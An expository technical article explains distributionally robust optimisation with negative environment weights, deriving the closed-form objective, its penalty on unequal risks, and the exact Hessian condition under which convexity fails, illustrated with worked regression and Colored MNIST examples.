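# Negative environment weights in distributionally robust optimisation and the loss of convexity

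## Worst-case risk across environments and why the usual version is convex

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, such as the coefficients of a prediction rule, when the probability distribution that determines its results is uncertain. The modeller specifies a set of candidate distributions and picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. DRO is useful in machine learning because predictors are often applied to data that differ from their training data.

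A common choice for the set of distributions is every distribution within some distance of the training data. Another is to mix several training datasets in different proportions. These proportions are usually nonnegative, which makes the problem easy to solve but limits what it can protect against.

### Environments and their risks

The training examples come from m data distributions, called environments, which might correspond to different hospitals, years or experimental conditions. Each example is a pair (X, Y) of covariates and a response. A linear predictor with coefficient vector b predicts Y as bᵀX, and its risk in environment e is its expected squared loss there, R_e(b) = E_e[(Y − bᵀX)²].

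The useful covariates can differ between environments. Arjovsky's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of photographs of cows from two countries. In the first country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the second 90% do. A classifier can do well on both collections by treating grass as a sign of a cow, and then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength is a hint that it is unreliable, and pooling the photographs removes that hint.

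Average-risk training, usually called empirical risk minimisation, pools the environments and minimises the sum of their risks, weighting each environment by its share of the data. If test data come from the same pooled distribution, and nothing else is known about it, no method does better in the long run. But a good average can hide poor performance in some environments. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds, so that only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% test accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

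### Group DRO and the worst mixture

Group DRO replaces the fixed shares with an adversary. It solves

min over b of max over w of Σ_e w_e R_e(b), with every w_e ≥ 0 and Σ_e w_e = 1.

A test population that draws from environment e with probability w_e has risk Σ_e w_e R_e(b), because expected loss is linear in the distribution. The inner maximum is therefore the highest risk over all mixtures of the training environments.

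That population is always a single environment. Suppose a predictor has risks 1, 2 and 4 in three environments. No weighted average of these numbers exceeds 4, and putting all the weight on the third environment gives 4. The same holds for any m:

Σ_e w_e R_e(b) ≤ Σ_e w_e · max_e R_e(b) = max_e R_e(b).

The permitted weights form a simplex (a triangle for three environments), and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. The group DRO objective is therefore F_0(b) = max_e R_e(b), where the subscript 0 is the lower limit on the weights. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) proves that the equality also holds for regret, the gap between a predictor's risk and the best risk attainable on the same distribution. Regret is convex in the weights rather than linear, because the best attainable risk is concave in them, and a convex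 function on a simplex also reaches its maximum at a corner.

Group DRO is now a standard tool. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists its uses in choosing the data mixture for language-model pretraining, aligning models with the preferences of different groups, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The gains in worst-group accuracy can be large. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an increase from 0.08 under average-risk training to 0.56 under group DRO, in an experiment on the Adult dataset with a shift between training and test.

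Group DRO also needs a group label for every training and validation example (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Another difficulty is that a large neural network can fit every training example perfectly. Its training loss is then zero in every group, so there is no difference between the average and the worst case. Sagawa and colleagues had to regularise strongly before group DRO helped. With a heavy penalty on the size of the network's weights, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on the bird images, against 21.3% for average-risk training with the same penalty.

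The environment with the highest loss can also be one that is merely hard. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) considers hospital patients who have had different tests. A group with uninformative tests will have a high loss whatever the model does, so group DRO will keep prioritising it at the expense of groups that could still improve. The paper's remedy is to subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for that group. This can change the solution considerably, but it only shifts each risk by a constant, so everything below about convexity still applies.

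### Why the objective is convex

A function f is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. In symbols, f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y) for all x and y and all θ between 0 and 1. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives an equivalent test for twice-differentiable functions, using the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. The function is convex exactly when H is positive semidefinite at every point, meaning that vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every vector v, so the function doesn't curve downward in any direction.

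Under squared loss, the risk R_e is convex in every environment, whatever the data distribution. Its Hessian is 2G_e, where G_e = E_e[XXᵀ] is the environment's Gram matrix, the matrix of second moments of the covariates. For any v, vᵀG_e v = E_e[(vᵀX)²] ≥ 0, so the Hessian is positive semidefinite. The risk may still be flat in some directions.

If the risk in each environment is convex, two rules make the group DRO objective convex too. First, a nonnegative weighted sum of convex functions is convex, which follows from multiplying each function's convexity inequality by its weight and adding the results. A negative weight would reverse the inequality, so this argument would fail. Second, the maximum of convex functions is convex. At any point θx + (1 − θ)y between x and y, the worst environment e has risk at most θR_e(x) + (1 − θ)R_e(y). This is at most θF_0(x) + (1 − θ)F_0(y), because F_0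 is at least as large as R_e everywhere.

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. This is not true of functions in general. For example, x³ − 3x has a local minimum at x = 1 but falls without bound as x goes to minus infinity. If a convex function were lower at some distant point y than at x, it would also be lower than at x everywhere on the segment between them, other than at x itself. That segment includes points arbitrarily close to x, so x could not be a local minimum. By similar reasoning, any point where the gradient of a convex function is zero is a global minimum. A descent method with suitable step sizes therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global, even though it uses only the local slope.

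F_0 has kinks at predictors where two environments tie for the highest risk, and it may have no gradient there, but this is only a minor difficulty. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) removes the maximum by adding one variable L and minimising L subject to R_e(b) ≤ L for every e, which is an ordinary convex program.

### What a saddle point adds

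Group DRO is a min-max problem that can be read as a game in which one player chooses b to lower Σ_e w_e R_e(b) and the other chooses w to raise it. Choosing second is never a disadvantage, because the second player sees the first player's choice. The value when w is chosen first (the max-min) is therefore at most the value when b is chosen first (the min-max). The difference is the duality gap.

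A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the gap is zero. John von Neumann proved the first one in 1928, and Maurice Sion's 1958 version covers this case. It applies if the value is continuous, convex in the minimiser's variable and concave in the maximiser's, both players choose from convex sets, and one of these sets is closed and bounded. The simplex of weights is closed and bounded. The value is convex in b for fixed nonnegative weights, and linear in w, and therefore concave, for fixed b. Group DRO is thus convex-concave. If both players have optimal choices b* and w*, the pair forms a saddle point, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

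One consequence of convexity is that some fixed reweighting of the training data could give the same solution as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues show that in the convex case, under mild conditions, a group DRO solution also minimises the average risk under some worst-case mixture of the groups. Finding that mixture is as hard as solving the original problem, so the result doesn't provide an easier way to solve it.

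Another consequence is a way to check how close b is to optimal. For any b and any mixture w, the lowest achievable worst-case risk lies between the minimum risk under w and the worst-case risk of b. If these two bounds are close, b is nearly optimal, and we can tell this without searching the rest of the space.

Simple algorithms also work. At each step, the one in Sagawa and colleagues draws an environment and an example from it, raises that environment's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes a gradient step to reduce the example's loss, with the step size scaled by the environment's weight. For convex losses with bounded values and gradients, over a bounded set of coefficients, the expected error of the averaged coefficients after T steps has an upper bound proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

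These results can fail when the risks are not convex. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one coefficient b and two risks, tanh(1 + b) and tanh(1 − b), each with a tiny multiple of b² added. The worst-case risk is smallest at b = 0, where both risks are about 0.76. But b = 0 is a local maximum of the equal mixture, whose risk falls almost to zero when b is far from 0 in either direction. By symmetry, no other mixture has a higher minimum risk. The duality gap is therefore about 0.76, and no reweighting of the data leads a learner to the robust solution.

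### Interpolation and extrapolation

Convexity is a statement about how easily one can solve the problem. Whether it is the right problem is another matter, and Arjovsky's thesis has a regression example that makes the difficulty plain. Let X₁ be standard normal noise, let Y be X₁ plus further standard normal noise, and let X₂ be k times Y plus standard normal noise again. X₁ is a cause of Y. X₂ is an effect of Y, and the coefficient k changes from one environment to the next. A predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has risk

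R_k(b) = (1 − b₁ − k b₂)² + (1 − k b₂)² + b₂².

Arjovsky takes two training environments, k = 10 and k = 20, and a test environment with k = −200. Minimising with the formula above, and with equal amounts of data from the two environments for average-risk training, gives these values:

| Predictor | b₁ | b₂ | Risk at k = 10 | Risk at k = 20 | Risk at k = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.285 | 0.084 | 277 |
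| Group DRO | 0.204 | 0.060 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 332 |
| Cause only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Group DRO lowers the worst training risk from 0.285 to 0.204 by relying slightly more on X₂, which makes the test result worse. The saddle-point weights are 0.67 on the first environment and 0.33 on the second, so group DRO gives the same solution as average-risk training on data mixed in those proportions. Every mixture of the training environments contains only large positive values of k, and in all of them X₂ predicts Y very well. Arjovsky calls this interpolation between the training environments. The example requires extrapolation, which means detecting that the relation between X₂ and Y changes across environments and preparing for it to change further.

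In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) describe the difference between interpolation and extrapolation geometrically. The mixtures with nonnegative weights form the convex hull of the training distributions, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Interpolation stays inside this hull, whereas extrapolation leaves it. Group DRO protects against changes in how often each environment occurs. It offers no guarantee if the differences between environments grow or, as *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes, if an environment itself changes. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) contrast group DRO with causal methods that estimate the directions in which the environments differ and protect against larger shifts along those directions.

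Krueger and colleagues go outside the convex hull by allowing negative weights, which favours predictors whose risk is equal in all environments. This would change nothing in Arjovsky's example with only two environments, because the group DRO predictor already has equal risks. With three environments, only predictors that ignore X₂ (b₂ = 0) have equal risks, because otherwise R_k(b) is a parabola in k and takes the same value at no more than two points. The best of these predictors is X₁ alone. For k = 10, 20 and 30, group DRO still puts weight on X₂ and has risks of about 0.40, 0.08 and 0.40.

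## How negative weights enter the worst-case objective

Group DRO is limited to the convex hull of the training distributions. Arjovsky proves that, under mild regularity conditions, a predictor with the lowest worst-case training risk is a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of some nonnegatively weighted sum of the training risks. The proof doesn't require the risks to be convex, so it also covers flexible predictors such as neural networks. Going outside the hull requires at least one negative weight.

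### The weight set

Negative-weight DRO still requires the weights to sum to 1, but lowers the limit on each weight from 0 to −γ, where γ ≥ 0. The adversary chooses from

W_γ = {w : Σ_e w_e = 1 and w_e ≥ −γ for every e},

and the objective is the highest weighted sum of risks over this set:

F_γ(b) = max over w in W_γ of Σ_e w_e R_e(b).

Because the weights sum to 1 and none can be below −γ, no weight can exceed 1 + γ(m − 1), the value it takes when the other m − 1 weights are all −γ. W_γ is the simplex of group DRO enlarged by a factor of 1 + γm about its centre, the point where all weights equal 1/m. With three environments and γ = 1/2, its corners are (2, −½, −½), (−½, 2, −½) and (−½, −½, 2). At γ = 0 it is the original simplex. At γ = −1/m it shrinks to the centre, which gives average-risk training when the environments are of equal size.

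This weight set comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, where Krueger and colleagues called the method minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) and wrote the lower limit as λ_min = −γ. They proposed it for models of any kind, but most of their experiments used V-REx, a variant that penalises the variance of the risks. In the conference version (Krueger, Caballero et al., 2021), they assume that the differences among training environments are representative of those at test time, which may be larger. Negative-weight distributionally robust optimisation (NegDRO), a 2024 method that estimates causal effects with linear models, uses the same weight set.

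### Solving for the worst weights

To find the adversary's best choice, write each weight as w_e = −γ + v_e. The new variables v_e are nonnegative and sum to 1 + γm, and the weighted sum becomes

Σ_e w_e R_e(b) = −γ Σ_e R_e(b) + Σ_e v_e R_e(b).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the adversary's choice. In the second, the adversary divides a fixed budget of 1 + γm among the environments. As in group DRO, the best division gives everything to the environment with the highest risk. That environment ends up with weight 1 + γ(m − 1) and every other environment with −γ, so

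F_γ(b) = (1 + γm) max_e R_e(b) − γ Σ_e R_e(b).

For the predictor from the previous section, with risks 1, 2 and 4, the worst weights at γ = ½ are −½, −½ and 2. The objective is then 6.5, compared with 4 under group DRO. If several environments tie for the highest risk, the adversary can split the budget among them in any way without changing the objective.

Let R̄(b) be the average of the m risks. Rearranging the formula gives

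F_γ(b) = max_e R_e(b) + γm [max_e R_e(b) − R̄(b)].

This is the group DRO objective plus a penalty on the gap between the worst risk and the average risk. The penalty is never negative, so F_γ(b) is at least as large as the worst risk and never decreases as γ grows. For a fixed w with a negative entry, the sum Σ_e w_e R_e(b) may fall without bound as b varies, because squared loss has no upper limit. Taking the maximum over w prevents this, since the maximum also covers nonnegative weights.

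With two environments, the penalty is γ|R_1(b) − R_2(b)|. With three or more, it differs from a penalty on all pairwise differences. Krueger and colleagues show that a pairwise penalty would weight each environment according to its rank, whereas F_γ gives all environments but the worst the same weight.

### Why a higher risk can lower the objective

If the risk in an environment other than the worst rises by a small amount δ and the other risks stay the same, F_γ falls by γδ. If the worst environment's risk rises by δ instead, F_γ rises by [1 + γ(m − 1)]δ. Predicting less well in an easy environment can therefore lower F_γ, as long as the risk in the worst environment rises little enough. Minimising F_γ still favours accurate prediction to some extent, because the weights sum to 1 and lowering every risk by δ therefore lowers F_γ by δ. The group DRO objective, by contrast, does not depend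 on the risk in an easy environment.

A higher risk in an easy environment has no benefit in itself. It is encouraged because a gap between the risks may be a sign that the predictor relies on a relation that varies between environments. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the class for 80% of the digits in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but only 10% at test time. A predictor that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy in all three.

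If the risk is the error rate, a rule that uses only colour has risks of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, so its objective F_γ is 20% + γ × 10%. An ideal rule that uses only shape has a risk of 25% in both, so its objective is 25% for every γ. Group DRO selects the colour rule, which has the lower risk in both training environments but is wrong 90% of the time at test time. Once γ exceeds 1/2, F_γ is lower for the shape rule.

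Arjovsky's regression example, in which X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ an effect with a varying coefficient k, shows how the solution changes as γ grows. For training environments with k = 10, 20 and 30, exact minimisation of F_γ gives the following predictors:

| γ | b₁ | b₂ | Risk at k = 10 | Risk at k = 20 | Risk at k = 30 | F_γ | Risk at k = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.402 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 155 |
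| 1 | 0.668 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 108 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.029 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 79 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between γ = 0 and γ = 2, the risk in the easy middle environment more than quadruples, while the worst risk rises by about a third. The predictor relies less on X₂, but still enough to do badly at k = −200. At γ ≈ 3, the best predictor jumps from one with b₂ ≈ 0.025 and a risk of about 61 at k = −200 to one that ignores X₂. The predictor that uses only the cause is a local minimum for every γ above 1/3, but another predictor has a lower objective until γ ≈ 3. Since this local minimum isn't global, F_γ is not convex for γ between 1/3 and about 3.

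### Equal risks in the limit

As γ grows without bound, only predictors with the same risk in every environment keep a finite objective. To see this, write the penalty as γ Σ_e [max_f R_f(b) − R_e(b)]. No term in the sum is negative, and the term for the easiest environment is the full difference between the highest and lowest risks. Therefore

F_γ(b) ≥ max_e R_e(b) + γ [max_e R_e(b) − min_e R_e(b)].

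If the risks of b differ, the right-hand side goes to infinity with γ. If they are equal, the penalty is zero and F_γ(b) is their common value for every γ. The limiting problem is therefore to minimise the common risk over the predictors that have equal risks. Krueger and colleagues use this argument to prove the limit for any model with finite risks.

The same inequality shows how fast the gap between the highest and lowest risks closes as γ grows. If some predictor has the same risk r in every environment, the minimiser of F_γ has an objective of at most r, so its gap is at most r/γ. In the regression example r = 1, so at γ = 2 the bound is 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.16.

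Sometimes negative weights change nothing. Let b* be a group DRO solution whose risks are all equal. For any predictor b and any γ ≥ 0,

F_γ(b) ≥ F_0(b) ≥ F_0(b*) = F_γ(b*).

The first inequality holds because the penalty is nonnegative, the second because b* minimises F_0, and the equality because the penalty is zero at b*. So b* is optimal for every γ, which is why negative weights don't help in Arjovsky's original example with only k = 10 and k = 20. Colored MNIST also has two training environments, but there the first is harder for any predictor that makes sensible use of colour. Group DRO leaves a gap between the two risks, so the penalty is positive at its solution.

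Whether equal risk is a good target depends on how the environments differ. It is a good target, for example, in a linear causal model where experimenters intervene by setting covariates to chosen values. Krueger and colleagues prove that three different interventions on each covariate are enough to ensure that a linear predictor with equal risk across environments has the causal coefficients. If a coefficient is wrong, the risks are equal only when the values chosen for some covariate satisfy a quadratic equation. That equation has at most two solutions, so a third value makes the risks unequal, as with the three values of k in the regression example.

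The proof relies on the noise in Y being the same everywhere. Fix k in the regression example, and let σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² be the noise variances of X₁, Y and X₂. The risk is

R(b) = (1 − b₁ − k b₂)² σ₁² + (1 − k b₂)² σ_Y² + b₂² σ₂².

If only σ₂² varies between environments, equal risk requires b₂ = 0, and the best remaining choice is b₁ = 1, the causal predictor. If only σ_Y² varies, equal risk requires b₂ = 1/k, and the best remaining choice is b₁ = 0, so the predictor uses only the effect. Krueger and colleagues use this calculation to explain why their methods do poorly when the noise in the response differs between environments. They also tried subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk, but this didn't solve the problem.

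Requiring equal risk can also increase error when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a classifier without covariates must guess between classes A and B, and A makes up 80% of one environment and 90% of the other. Always guessing A gives error rates of 20% and 10%. The only rule with equal risks is to toss a coin, which gives an error rate of 50% in both environments. In a similar example where the two kinds of mistake carry different losses, Krueger and colleagues note that the equal-risk rule minimises the worst case over every possible mix. This is useful if B could become the more common class, but a user who expects moderate changes would do better to guess A.

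### Extrapolated environments and negative probabilities

Because expected loss is linear in the distribution, each corner of W_γ can be read as a new environment. If P_e is the distribution in environment e and P̄ is the equal mixture of all m, the corner that favours e corresponds to

P_e + γm (P_e − P̄).

This starts at environment e and moves further away from the average, which exaggerates how e differs from it. If the test distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions with weights in W_γ, its risk is at most F_γ(b), so a low value of the objective guarantees a low test risk.

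In Colored MNIST, the reading works well at only one corner. If the environments differ only in how often colour agrees with the class, the rate of agreement at the corner that favours the first environment is 80% − γ × 10%. At γ = 7 this is 10%, the same as in the test environment. At the other corner the rate is 90% + γ × 10%, which exceeds 100% when γ > 1, so no dataset can match it. At γ = 7, for example, the rate would be 160%, and −60% of the digits would have the wrong colour.

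A weighted sum like this is a signed mixture. Its total mass is 1, but some outcomes may have negative mass. At the corner that favours e, an outcome has negative mass if its probability in e is less than γm/(1 + γm) times its average probability over the environments. An outcome that is possible elsewhere but never occurs in e therefore has negative mass for every γ > 0. With two normal distributions of different variances, the corner that favours the narrower one always has negative density far from the centre, because the narrower distribution has much thinner tails.

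Krueger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two independent binary covariates and four environments, in which (P(X₁ = 1), P(X₂ = 1)) is (0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9). The relation between the covariates and Y is the same in all four. At γ = 1/2, the corner that favours the last environment has weight 2.5 on it and −0.5 on each of the others. The masses work out as follows:

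| (X₁, X₂) | Average of the four environments | Last environment | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.32 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.38 |

The extrapolation raises P(X₁ = 1) from 0.6 to 0.8, which is reasonable, but it also raises P(X₂ = 1) from 0.9 to 1.7, which is too large to be a probability. The covariates also stop being independent, because the mass on (1, 1) is 1.12 and independence would require 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36. The extrapolation yields a real distribution, with all four masses nonnegative, only up to γ = 1/21 (about 0.048), where P(X₂ = 1) has risen from 0.9 to just 0.98.

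Krueger and colleagues interpret a negative mass on an example as a positive mass with the sign of the loss reversed, so this corner rewards the predictor for mistakes on examples with X₂ = 0. The effect of this reward is limited because F_γ is never below the average risk. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) applies the weights directly to the risks, so it doesn't need a distribution. This makes the objective well defined, but some of the environments it guards against could never occur.

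Rosenfeld and colleagues also doubt that the weight set captures what people mean by extrapolation. They derive the same closed form and observe that the adversary still chooses from m options, as in group DRO, although extrapolation should be fundamentally harder. They do find that negative weights make a large difference in a repeated version of the game, where a new set of weights arrives each round and the learner tries to minimise its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. If the weights are nonnegative and the risks strongly convex (curved upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction), minimising the average risk over the environments seen so far keeps regret over T rounds at most proportional to log T. If the weights can be negative, an adversary who reacts to the learner's choices can force regret proportional to T. Even if the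 adversary must fix the sequence of weights in advance, making regret grow more slowly than T is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP.

Negative weights can make the extrapolated risks non-convex. In the four-environment example, the corner that favours the first environment has P(X₂ = 1) = −0.7. Since X₂ is either 0 or 1, this is also its second moment, so the squared-loss risk at that corner curves downward as b₂ varies. In an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues note that extrapolated risks need not be convex even when the original risks are, and ask when they would be.

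## Why the objective stops being convex in the predictor

The formula for F_γ has two layers. The inner layer turns a predictor b into a list of m risks, and the outer layer turns that list into one number, the worst weighted sum:

h(r_1, …, r_m) = max over w in W_γ of Σ_e w_e r_e.

The outer function h is convex for every γ, even when some weights are negative, because each weighted sum is linear in the risks and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Under squared loss, each risk is also convex in b. The loss of convexity comes from composing h with the risks.

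### A worst case that falls when a risk rises

A convex function of a convex function need not be convex. For example, h(r) = −r is linear and therefore convex, but substituting r = b² gives −b², which is concave. Multiplying a convex risk by a negative weight likewise makes it concave.

Boyd and Vandenberghe give a composition rule that excludes such cases. If the outer function and all the inner functions are convex, the combination is convex as long as the outer function never falls when one of its arguments rises. For a single smooth inner function g, the reason is visible in the second derivative of h(g(b)), which is

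h″(g(b)) g′(b)² + h′(g(b)) g″(b).

The first term is nonnegative because h is convex. The second term is the slope of h times the curvature of g, and that curvature is also nonnegative. If the slope of h is negative, the second term is negative wherever g curves upward, and it may outweigh the first.

In F_γ, the slope of h with respect to an environment's risk is that environment's weight. Under group DRO no weight is negative, so h never falls when a risk rises. With γ > 0, every environment except the worst has weight −γ, so h falls when one of their risks rises. As long as the same environment stays worst, h is linear and its second derivative is zero, so the first term can't offset the negative weights.

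An objective can stay convex even when it penalises unequal risks. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and Ruszczyński (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning with Weakly Convex Losses*, use the average loss plus a multiple, between 0 and 1, of the expected amount by which the loss exceeds its average. This objective is convex if the loss is convex. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) has a similar result for a system with several units: the system's risk is convex if each unit's risk is convex and the function that combines them is convex and monotonic. Its examples include functions that penalise units with risks above the average.

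What matters is the size of the penalty. Another way to write the negative-weight objective is

F_γ(b) = R̄(b) + (1 + γm) [max_e R_e(b) − R̄(b)].

With a general multiplier a in place of 1 + γm, a small increase δ in the risk of one of the easier environments raises the average by δ/m and changes the objective by (1 − a)δ/m. This change is nonnegative if and only if a is at most 1. Group DRO has a = 1, so it applies the largest penalty on the gap between the worst and average risks that the composition rule allows, and any positive γ exceeds that limit.

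Combining the risks in a different way would not avoid this. In Colored MNIST, the rule that uses only colour has a lower training risk in both environments than the ideal rule that uses only shape. An objective that depends only on the training risks can therefore favour the shape rule only if it sometimes falls when a risk rises. The composition rule then does not guarantee that the objective is convex in the predictor.

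The rule is only a sufficient condition, though. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of √(1 + b²), which is convex even though the square root is concave and so the rule doesn't apply. F_γ may likewise stay convex for some positive γ, and under squared loss we can say exactly when.

### The exact condition under squared loss

The Hessian of a weighted sum of squared-loss risks is 2 Σ_e w_e G_e, where w_e is the weight and G_e the Gram matrix of environment e. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced NegDRO in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*. They point out that the Hessian need not be positive semidefinite when some weights are negative, and they name this as the source of NegDRO's nonconvexity.

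But F_γ is a maximum over many weighted sums, and a maximum can be convex even if some of the functions in it are not. Only the weights that the adversary actually uses should count. At any b where environment e has a strictly higher risk than all the others, these weights are 1 + γ(m − 1) on e and −γ elsewhere, so the Hessian of F_γ is 2C_e, where

C_e = [1 + γ(m − 1)] G_e − γ Σ_{f≠e} G_f.

Suppose no two environments have the same risk at every b. Then F_γ is convex if and only if C_e is positive semidefinite for every environment e that is strictly worst at some b.

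One direction is immediate. If e is strictly worst at b, it stays worst at all predictors near b, so F_γ is quadratic there with Hessian 2C_e. If vᵀC_e v < 0 for some vector v, F_γ curves downward along v and so isn't convex.

For the other direction, let Q_e(b) be the weighted sum with weight 1 + γ(m − 1) on e and −γ on every other environment. F_γ is the maximum of all m functions Q_e. An environment that is never strictly worst can be dropped from this maximum, since it could only matter at predictors where it ties for the highest risk. Because the risks are different quadratic functions, every such predictor has others arbitrarily close to it where a single environment is worst, so by continuity the maximum over the remaining environments is also correct at the ties. If C_e is positive semidefinite for every remaining environment, F_γ is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore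 convex. The kinks at the ties do not break convexity, because this maximum can only have kinks that point downward, like the one in |b| at zero.

For squared loss, this answers the convexity question that Krueger and colleagues raise in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. With other convex losses, the Hessian usually changes with b, so the corresponding matrix has to be positive semidefinite throughout the region where e is the worst environment.

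The condition is easier to interpret after dividing by 1 + γm. Wang and colleagues use this rescaling, which doesn't affect the minimiser. It turns the objective into

max_e R_e(b) − c R̄(b), where c = γm/(1 + γm).

The fraction c is 0 for group DRO and approaches 1 as γ grows. C_e is positive semidefinite exactly when, for every direction v,

E_e[(vᵀX)²] ≥ c × (the average of E_f[(vᵀX)²] over all m environments f).

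For the objective to be convex, the covariates in the worst environment must therefore have a second moment of at least c times the average in every direction. If the second moment is smaller than this in some direction, the worst environment's risk curves upward too little there to offset the subtracted curvature of the other risks, so the objective curves downward. The same fraction c appears in the threshold for negative mass at a corner.

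In Arjovsky's regression example, where X₂ is k times Y plus noise and k is 10, 20 or 30, F_γ stops being convex at γ ≈ 0.061. This is well before γ = 1/3, where the predictor that uses only the cause becomes a local minimum. The risk of a given predictor is either constant in k or an upward-opening parabola, so the environment with k = 20 is never strictly worst, and only the matrices C_e for k = 10 and k = 30 need checking. For k = 10, C_e has diagonal entries 1 and 201 − 2200γ, and both off-diagonal entries are 10 − 30γ. Its determinant is 101 − 1600γ − 900γ², which becomes negative at γ ≈ 0.061. The matrix for k = 30 remains positive semidefinite until γ ≈ 1.54.

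The noise in Y partly determines which environments are ever worst. Adding independent noise with variance u to Y in one environment raises the risk there by u for every predictor and leaves the Gram matrices unchanged. Vielma (2026), in *Convex analysis for composite functions without K-convexity*, proves a general theorem that covers such shifts. If a constant u_e is added to each risk and treated as a variable alongside b, then under mild conditions the resulting function is jointly convex in b and the constants if and only if every weighted sum the outer function can select is convex in b. For F_γ, this means that all m matrices C_e must be positive semidefinite, including those of environments that are never worst at the actual noise levels.

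Convexity at one set of noise levels is a weaker property. An example in Vielma's paper uses the absolute value as its outer function. The function |b²/2| is convex because b²/2 never takes the negative values on which the absolute value decreases. But |b²/2 + u| has a local maximum at b = 0 for any negative u, so it is not convex. Someone who knows the Gram matrices but not the noise levels must therefore check all m matrices to be sure that F_γ is convex.

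### An example with one coefficient

Consider two environments and a single covariate. In environment 1, X has second moment 1, and Y is uncorrelated with X and has second moment 7, with both means equal to zero. In environment 2, X has second moment 4 and Y is equal to X. The risks are

R_1(b) = b² + 7 and R_2(b) = 4(b − 1)².

They are equal when 3b² − 8b − 3 = 0, which has the solutions b = −1/3 and b = 3. Between these points environment 1 is worse, and outside them environment 2 is worse. With m = 2, the adversary puts weight 1 + γ on the worse environment and −γ on the other. Between −1/3 and 3 this gives

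F_γ(b) = (1 + γ)(b² + 7) − 4γ(b − 1)² = (1 − 3γ)b² + 8γb + 7 + 3γ.

Outside the interval, F_γ(b) = (4 + 3γ)b² − 8(1 + γ)b + 4 − 3γ. This parabola opens upward for every γ, and its lowest point lies between b = 1 and b = 4/3, where the formula doesn't apply. F_γ therefore falls as b approaches the interval from either side, so every minimum lies in the interval or at one of its ends.

At γ = 0 the minimiser is b = 0, with risks of 7 and 4. As γ grows, the minimiser moves left as b = −4γ/(1 − 3γ), reaching −1/3 at γ = 1/15. Both risks are then 64/9, or about 7.11, a rise of only 0.11 in the harder environment and 3.11 in the easier one. The minimiser stays at −1/3 for every larger γ, because the two risks are equal there and the value of F_γ at that point does not depend on γ. The risks are also equal at b = 3, where both are 16.

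| γ | Second derivative between −1/3 and 3 | Global minimiser | Minimum of F_γ | F_γ(2) | F_γ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| 1/15 | 1.6 | −1/3 | 7.11 | 11.47 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 7.11 | 13.33 | 16 |
| 3/5 | −1.6 | −1/3 | 7.11 | 15.2 | 16 |
| 1 | −4 | −1/3 | 7.11 | 18 | 16 |

The objective is not convex when γ > 1/3, because the coefficient 1 − 3γ is then negative. The Hessian condition gives the same threshold, because the second moment of X in environment 1 is 1, which is 40% of the average of 2.5, and the fraction c reaches 40% at γ = 1/3.

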